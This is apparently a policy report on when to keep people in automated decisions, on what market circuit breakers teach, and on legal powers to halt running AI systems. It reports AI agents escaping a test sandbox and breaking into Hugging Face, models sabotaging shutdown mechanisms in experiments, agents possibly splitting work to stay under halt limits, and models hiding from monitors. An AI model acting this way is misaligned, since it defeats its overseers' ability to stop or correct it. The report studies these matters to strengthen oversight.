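Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks lawmakers give too little weight to the harm from keeping people involved. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she argues that the law should sometimes require automation where it outperforms people, and in some circumstances "prohibit human intervention". She wants lawmakers to compare machines with the people they would replace on six points: performance, scale and access, how explainable the decisions are, how traceable failures are, prospects for improvement, and liability. She thinks that in most debates, people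 list the machine's faults but take the person's for granted. She attributes this partly to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place.

Human review can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Its reviewer corrects 60 of the errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. That introduces 1,998 new errors, or about 33 for every one corrected. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about six in every 10,000 correct decisions. That limit falls as AI becomes more accurate, so fewer reviewers will meet it.

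But this calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If a reviewer wrongly blocks a permanent deletion, the data survives and somebody has to resubmit the request, whereas a patient may die if a reviewer changes a correct dose of medicine to a wrong one. Lobel's argument is much stronger for the dose than for the deletion, because a reviewer who can only delay an action will usually cause less harm than one who can replace the machine's answer with a worse one.

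Lobel's best example comes from aviation, where planes at high altitude may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot controls their height. The rule shows that regulators can require automation for safety, but it covers one well-tested task and doesn't ban human intervention. Pilots still monitor the instruments and can switch the autopilot off, though they must then tell air traffic control.

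Her other main example is California's attempt to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom, who later vetoed the broad workplace bill SB 7, vetoed one truck bill in 2023 and a nearly identical one in 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes and argues that an operator's override could make the trucks less safe. She also cites the US road safety agency's finding that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software would fail in a driver's place. She is right, though, that lawmakers should consider safety separately from truckers' jobs, because requiring an operator who makes the truck more dangerous is a poor way to protect employment.

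In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price share some of Lobel's concerns but don't go as far. They point out that law already affects whether people stay in automated decisions or leave them. They also warn that when policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process, this solves nothing if the person isn't good at the things the algorithm does badly.

A ban on human intervention would need strong evidence for the specific task, and someone would have to keep checking that the evidence still held. Software that beat doctors on last year's scans may do worse after a hospital buys a new scanner. Lawmakers could bar staff from overriding individual decisions but still let someone halt the whole system when its results get worse. This would preserve most of the accuracy that Lobel wants.

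### What care saves, and who pays for it

Skipping review saves less time than it seems to, because people have to fix the errors that get through. At He and colleagues' company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. If many were new, the company's record output included a good deal of work fixing AI's mistakes.

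Selective review also takes far less work. If the 0.8% of actions that Anthropic found to be irreversible is typical, the company with 200 agents would have to review 48 of its 6,000 actions an hour, enough work for two people. The productivity argument against approving all 6,000 is strong, but it is weak if only those 48 need approval, provided the company can identify them.

A company that reviews carefully when its rivals don't may lose business to them. If review adds 5% to its prices and customers can't see the difference in risk, many will choose the cheaper rival, at least until something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that prevent reckless companies from outcompeting careful ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government for help in pacing AI development.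 They said that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. These employees have experienced the pressure directly, although a common rule might also suit the large companies they work for.

A rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but customers still pay the extra 5%. The rule also works only if inspectors can distinguish real review from nominal review. Otherwise, a company that pays someone to click "approve" can charge less than one that pays ten experts to read, and its apparent compliance makes it look careful. Competitors abroad may escape the rule, which matters more for software that anyone can buy online than for a power company with no local rival.

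Human review would cost small companies more relative to their size. If a firm had four agents that each took 30 actions an hour, and the gate covered 1% of those actions, the firm would need to review about one an hour. That is two minutes of work, but someone has to be available to do it day and night. The firm could share reviewers with other firms, which would mean having outsiders judge its actions, or let its agents wait until the office opens.

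## What have automatic trading halts shown?

A triggered pause needs nobody on duty, so it avoids most of the staffing cost of an approval gate. Financial markets have the longest record of such pauses. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide "circuit breakers" in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day. Software now does most of the trading, so the halts must work on systems that send thousands of orders a second.

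### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The main securities regulator, the SEC, investigated it jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. They found that the major indices were already down more than 4% for the day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes.

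At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The company set its software to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied what happened next using records of every account that traded the contract. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts. But they keep their holdings small, and the 16 most active accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 as prices fell.

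High-frequency traders also made the fund's software sell faster, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the software sells 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders then double the volume by trading contracts back and forth, the software sells 9,000, even though no new buyer has appeared.

By 2:45:28 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. Two weeks later, CME's executive chairman described the last second before trading halted to a Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). He explained that some traders had left stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1,062 points to 1,060.25. That set off others, which pushed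 it to 1,059, where another order for 150 took it to 1,056. More stop orders were waiting below that, but CME's software limited such chains to six points and halted trading for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price reached 1,097.

A person who reviewed these orders one at a time would have found little to reject, because the programs did the damage by reacting to one another. Duffy testified that nobody had reported a trade made in error, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern as on the previous three days.

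### What five seconds did

The pause worked by changing how the exchange matched orders. It was too short for anyone to analyze the market. Normally, a sell order takes the best available offers to buy, and at 2:45:28 there were hardly any. During the pause, traders and their programs could submit, change or cancel orders at stated prices, but no trades took place. Five seconds gave trading software ample time to respond to low prices, which it can do in milliseconds. CME then held the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, which sets one price from all the accumulated orders. The pause also broke the chain of stop orders, because without trades there was no new price to trigger the next one. CME's staff had made the human judgments earlier, when they chose the six-point threshold and the five-second length.

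The pause didn't stop the original seller. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's software kept selling until 2:51. The fund therefore sold around half its order after the pause, while the price was rising. The market recovered because enough buyers had returned to absorb the selling.

Duffy had an interest in crediting CME's system, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But CFTC staff also found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, according to the futures trade association FIA. A committee that advised both regulators thought the pause had worked well, though FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's concern that five seconds could be too short after major news.

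Individual stocks had no common pause across exchanges, and some kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched the consulting company Accenture to a slower form of trading at 2:46:10, but less than two minutes later its shares sold for one cent. Duffy believed that orders had moved to other exchanges without comparable protection. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The Dow's fall of about 9% did not trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. It was just short of the 10% limit, and the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. in any case.

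### The rules that followed

Regulators responded with automatic limits at several levels, from the single order to the whole market.

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US price bands for single stocks | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds; for most large companies the band is 5% above and below the average of the past five minutes | No trades outside the band, then a pause of at least five minutes |
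| US market-wide halt, first two levels | The S&P 500 is 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | All US stock and stock-option trading stops for 15 minutes, at most once a day per level |
| US market-wide halt, third level | The S&P 500 is 20% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| US market access rule | An order fails a broker's automated check | The order does not reach the exchange |
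| EU "kill functionality" | The trading firm decides to use it | The firm cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders at once |

The price bands apply on every exchange, so traders can't avoid them by sending an order to a different one. They also block trades at absurd prices, which a halt alone doesn't do.

The market-wide limits have a longer history, which shows how outdated a fixed number can become. The SEC order that made the current levels permanent (Federal Register, 2022) traces their development. The first limit, in 1988, was a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then 12%. By 1996 stock prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the limit to 350 points, and in October 1997 the market hit it with a fall of 4.54%. Trading stopped for 30 minutes, and 24 minutes after it resumed, the market reached the second limit and closed for the day. SEC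 staff concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year, but set them at 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high to trigger a halt in the 2010 crash.

The SEC proposed the market access rule before the crash and adopted it that November. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the rule requires a broker's controls to address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. These checks take place before an order reaches the market, and the broker is responsible for them even if a customer's software created the order.

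The EU rule, in force since 2018, requires trading firms to be able to stop their own systems. A firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client behind it, so that it can stop one program without stopping the rest. Its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. Canceling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and the firm must also keep the faulty program from sending new orders.

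### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its software quickly. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to an unused function that Knight had left in its order router. Knight installed new code incorrectly, so some customer orders activated the old function, which couldn't recognize when an order had been filled and kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, the router sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Courthouse News quotes the SEC's finding that Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold borrowed shares) $3.15 billion in 74 others.

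Knight's staff had a chance to prevent it before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff made the problem worse. According to the SEC's formal order, they removed the new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

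A simple automatic limit would have done much better. Knight sent almost 19,000 orders for every customer order. Brokers legitimately split large orders into many small ones, but even a limit of 1,000 per customer order would probably have stopped the router within minutes. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also had not linked the account that received the unwanted shares to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure.

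The exchanges' own pauses could not fill this gap. At the time, a single stock generally had to move 10% within five minutes to trigger one, and only 37 of the 154 stocks moved more than 10% at all. Price limits respond to disorder in the market, and a firm can lose a great deal of money without causing much disorder.

Knight was already subject to the market access rule, so a legal duty to have controls did not guarantee that they worked. The SEC found that Knight's annual review had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended, without considering how the router might malfunction. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was much smaller than its trading loss, which nearly destroyed the company. The risk of such a loss was a much stronger incentive to have a working stop.

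### Selling before the halt

A trading halt can encourage the selling it is meant to contain. Investors who expect a halt may sell early, since they won't be able to sell once it begins. If enough do, the price falls faster to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with and without a halt. In the model, investors become less willing to hold stocks as the limit approaches because they risk being unable to trade, so the price must drop further to attract buyers. They then examined E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a limit, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose, as the model predicted. The data can't fully separate fear of a halt from fear of whatever was already driving prices down, but the model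 helps explain why the halt itself could matter.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the rule was triggered on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. On the second of those days, January 7, the market closed within half an hour of opening. After the 15-minute halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had to hurry. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize prices and delayed the market's adjustment to new information.

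These limits were close to those that had failed in the US in 1997, when trading halted first at about 4.5% and then at about 7%. Many in the US industry suspected afterward that having the two limits so close together had added to the selling. China had even more reason to set wide limits, because its stock prices normally move more than American ones.

Market-wide halts can also interact with price limits on individual stocks. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that had reached their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits on prices was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3% of a halt.

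One remedy is to base halts on something other than price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a theoretical model that a halt triggered by volatility reduces the magnet effect. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence that a market isn't working instead of relying on price alone. A large price fall may be a sensible response to bad news, in which case a halt only delays it.

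### August 2015 and March 2020

The new price bands had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower after a slump in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day. Most of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks but trade like a single one. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying one and selling the other. Each pause followed the rule for its own security, but with many of the underlying stocks paused or not yet open, the firms couldn't price the funds reliably, and some large funds briefly fell by more than a third.

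The market-wide halts at 7%, 13% and 20% went unused until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the first level was triggered on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), from a group of exchanges advised by trading firms, found that more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time. CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand about a minute late, after hearing the announcement on a conference call. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

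The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that there was no apparent harm but considered the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices are usually most volatile at the opening and settle afterward even without a halt, and some stocks became more volatile after a halt. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts and suggested that it would probably have been fine without them.

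The studies also disagree about whether traders rushed to sell as a halt approached. The Working Group noted that prices fell further after each halt but never reached the 13% level, and took this as evidence against a magnet effect. WFE, the exchanges' global trade association, found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts. Chen and colleagues looked at a much longer period, so selling could have increased as the market approached the limit, then slowed just before the market reached it. WFE has a stake in the result because its members run the halts. Four halts in eight trading days, all with the same cause, are also too few to settle the question.

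Single-stock pauses became common during the same weeks. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that they affected more than 28% of stocks listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq in March, compared with 1.4% in January. The Working Group found that exchange-traded products were less likely to pause again soon after a market-wide halt if their exchange could extend the reopening auction when the price was too far from its starting range.

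### Regulators on AI agents in trading

Regulators have begun to consider trading systems that learn or plan instead of following fixed instructions. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that market stress creates chances to profit, and act to make such stress more likely. It also warned that many firms could rely on similar models and take similar positions, which would amplify a fall in prices. A halt addresses the second problem better than the first, because a model that profits from disorder might learn to plan its trades around the halt.

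In December 2025 FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, warned in its annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended, and that their many steps could make decisions hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do, but it did not create new rules. The market access rule already covers an AI agent's orders because it applies to every order a broker sends.

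### What carries over to AI agents

A market's price shows trouble regardless of the cause, but AI agents have no equivalent measure. A company could limit the money an agent spends, the records it deletes or the messages it sends, but each limit would miss some kinds of harm. The ratio that would have exposed Knight's problem is one of the more promising measures, because an agent that takes thousands of actions on a task that normally needs ten has probably gone wrong. That ratio wouldn't catch an agent that does all its damage in one step, as at PocketOS. CME's method is more useful in that case. Its software calculated how far the waiting stop orders would move the price and halted trading before they executed. Similarly, a cloud host's software could calculate how much live data a command would destroy and block the command if the amount was too large.

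A halt also works only if someone can stop all the activity from one place. CME could do this for the E-mini because the contract traded nowhere else, but Accenture's shares kept falling on other exchanges. As Perez noted, AI agents pose the same problem because many actors share control over them. A partial solution, modeled on the market access rule, is to make whoever connects an agent to the outside world responsible for stopping it. A bank can refuse an agent's payments and a cloud host can refuse its deletions without knowing anything about the model behind them. But neither can see what the agent does elsewhere, so a harmful plan spread across several services could stay below every limit.

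The comparison is weakest for restarts. In 2010 trading could safely resume after five seconds because the pause gave other traders time to buy. A single agent deleting files would probably continue after a five-second pause, because nothing comparable would counteract it. Knight's router would also have continued after a 15-minute pause. A timed restart suits a temporary imbalance among many systems. For example, if thousands of agents are overloading a shared service by retrying failed requests, a short automatic pause could work much as it did at CME. A faulty program, however, should stay off until someone has found the fault.

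A halt must also leave the system in a safe state. When trading halts, investors can't sell, but they keep their shares and cash. An AI agent halted halfway through moving a database could leave the records split between the old system and the new one. Developers would need to build in points where the agent can stop safely, or a way to return to the last such point.

The magnet effect could appear in AI agents in a different form. An agent that can see the limit, and whose training rewards finishing the task, might hurry to finish before a halt or split its work to stay below the limit. Its operators might do the same to avoid interruptions. Hiding the exact limit from the agent would help, at least until the agent inferred it from experience.

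The exchanges' rules for testing and reviewing halts would be the easiest to apply to AI agents. US exchanges hold regular industry-wide tests of the market-wide halt, and the largest trading firms must take part in at least one a year. The exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any real halt, and they must also review the rules after a 5% fall that doesn't trigger one. Limits on AI agents would need more frequent review, because an agent's normal pace of work could double with its next model. By comparison, the 250-point drop in the Dow that once triggered a halt took about eight years to shrink from 12% of the index to 4.5%.

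## Who may stop an AI system that is already running?

A stock exchange runs its own market, and its rules specify when trading stops and who restarts it. Few AI systems have anything comparable. Two stops in the summer of 2026 relied on whatever powers and defenses were available, because no law on AI provided for either stop.

### Two stops in the summer of 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of security and infrastructure organizations could use, with added filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to the company's description quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier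 AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI, reports that the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a new filter that blocked the method, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

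Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority for the order was plausible but the facts were unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions that authority. US export rules don't count showing a foreigner compiled software as an export, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. According to the essay, there is little reason to treat access to a model more strictly because someone might copy its abilities from its answers. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials were trying to intervene for safety reasons and that the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool available. CEPA notes that the order came without warning or a transition period and hurt the people who used the models to defend against cyberattacks.

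The second stop came in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, but it could only shut the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI could have shut down the agents themselves, but it didn't trace the intrusion to them until four days later.

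### Four questions about a stop

According to Perez, a law must settle what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree. In June, Anthropic could easily cut off access to its model, but there was a dispute over whether the government should have the power to order this, whether one bypass was enough evidence, and whether officials or the developer should make the final judgment about the model's safety.

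An escalator is the simplest case. Anyone may press the red stop button, anyone can see the danger, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, on February 27, 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in the steps without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

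A chemical plant is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators and automatic systems have to shut it down in a set order. The law also has to give the person who notices the danger a way to alert the person allowed to act. In California, any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one.

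On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so passengers, drivers and controllers share the decision. If someone pulls the alarm between stations on a modern British train, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled train at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and after seeing no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

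Perez lists six places to halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Stopping the model prevents new decisions, but the bank may still carry out payments the agent has already ordered. If the company cuts the agent's connection to the bank, the agent may try another payment service. If a cloud host shuts down the agent's server, someone can start the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that show which payments went out, and none of these measures recovers money already sent.

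An agent may also resist being stopped. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's. These tests were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark with more realistic situations. Agents can instead obey too readily. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A reliable stop therefore needs a check on who is giving the order and controls that the agent can't change, such as the bank's power to cancel the agent's login.

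### What the incident records show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, to see how often anyone stops a harmful system. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each independently coded 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. A later apology, lawsuit or withdrawal did not count as stopping it.

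Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew systems in 76 cases, agencies or other executive officials ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off service in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system caused the other 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez classified 506 of these as legal or institutional gaps, in which the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use. The other 126 were technical gaps. This is the source of Perez's finding that four gaps in five are legal, but the proportion varies greatly:

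| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that don't act autonomously | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Systems that act autonomously over many steps | 5 | 30 | 14% |

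The first four rows and the last three are two breakdowns of the same 632 incidents. On these figures, a law that only gave officials the authority to stop AI would often fail with autonomous systems, because nobody has built the means to stop them. But the last row contains 35 incidents, and only six of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The study therefore provides very little direct evidence about agents that delete databases or pay suppliers.

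Machine coding may have distorted the results. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they would often have agreed by chance because "no stop" was by far the most common answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on this question and only 0.32 on whether a stop had been feasible. The models may also have been wrong when they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard or important, and changed the coding of five.

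A bigger problem is that Perez instructed both models to count harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. By a keyword count, both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Counting them that way is reasonable, because Perez acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. Perez also tested the effect of dropping the rule, and the legal share fell to 68% at the lowest. But that test covered only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement between the models. It left out the many cases in which they agreed because they had both followed the rule.

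The 80% without a stop also doesn't measure the chance that a harmful AI system will go unstopped, because the database records what people report, and quiet, successful stops attract little attention. Many of the harms were also over before anyone could have intervened. The difference between informational and physical harm is probably more reliable than either headline figure, because it is large and depends less heavily on a few close calls.

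### The EU's stop button

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven. That count somewhat understates how common such requirements are in AI law, because thirteen of the 40 are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which bind nobody. All seven binding requirements are among the remaining fifteen. Four of the seven apply only to a service or its use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

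The other three, from South Korea, Vietnam and the EU, apply to a running system. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency because no single agency is in charge. Vietnam's authorities can order a suspension after a serious incident.

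Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, the overseer's stop button or similar procedure must bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. A single definition for both hiring software and medical devices would be hard to write, but the Act could have required each developer to write its own.

No public authority can press the stop button or order anyone else to press it. Under Article 26(5), an organization that uses a system must suspend it if it has reason to think that following the developer's instructions creates a risk, and must inform the developer or distributor and the regulator. But the organization usually can't inspect the model, so it depends on the developer for much of the evidence. Regulators can require a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they can allow it up to 15 working days to do so. An agent making 300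 changes an hour around the clock could make more than 100,000 in that time.

A full procedure would also specify which parts to halt and in what order, what records to preserve, who confirms that the system has stopped, and who may restart it. The AI Act mostly regulates the order in which companies and authorities inform one another. It doesn't require anyone to check that a system has stopped.

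### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law written for AI lets an official halt a running system, and Executive Order 14,409, signed a week before the June directive, didn't create that power. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would create it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would cover companies that run such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

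The bill would require these companies to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says they would also have to be able to throttle the system, but the bill only requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider mandating this.

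Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after determining that one had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
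- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires a minimum amount of harm, so the Secretary could intervene early in the others. But officials and developers could easily disagree about what a model was pursuing or concealing, and the developer would have most of the evidence.

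A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

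Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both of the summer's events, but it might not have applied to either. In the June case, someone had shown a way around Anthropic's filters, which doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the July break-in began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines one type of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be better to settle this question in the bill's text before an attack happens.

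A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let officials intervene earlier, before an incident occurs, if they can predict it. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act include several AI safety groups. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of those groups, argues that companies able to shut down their agents will be able to use them in riskier settings and win more customers. The objections to the bill concern both too little control and too much:

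- Semafor notes that capable models may resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. The bill requires companies to be able to shut a system down, but it doesn't require the mechanism to be out of the system's reach.
- TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the risk to businesses that depend on a model. The Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this duty for an emergency order.
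- R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which is about the June directive, asks whether the government can now shut down American AI whenever someone finds a flaw, since all software has flaws. The bill sets a higher bar than that, but it wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again.
- Perez objects that orders would go only to the company operating the system. A cloud host or payment service that could cut an agent off would be under no duty to do so.

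The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and the bill would still need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

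### A safe halt and a way back

Stopping a machine can make it more dangerous. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

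Stopping an AI agent can create new risks. If the agent watches for fraud, stopping it lets the next fraudulent payment through. If it has left instructions with other programs, those programs may keep carrying them out unsupervised. To halt the agent safely, someone would therefore have to cancel its logins and pending instructions, save the logs, and hand any essential work to a person or a simpler system. The company has to prepare all of this before an emergency.

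Aviation has the most complete procedure for a restart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, days after the plane's second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the repairs each plane needed.

| Question | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI Kill Switch Act | Boeing 737 MAX grounding |
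|---|---|---|---|
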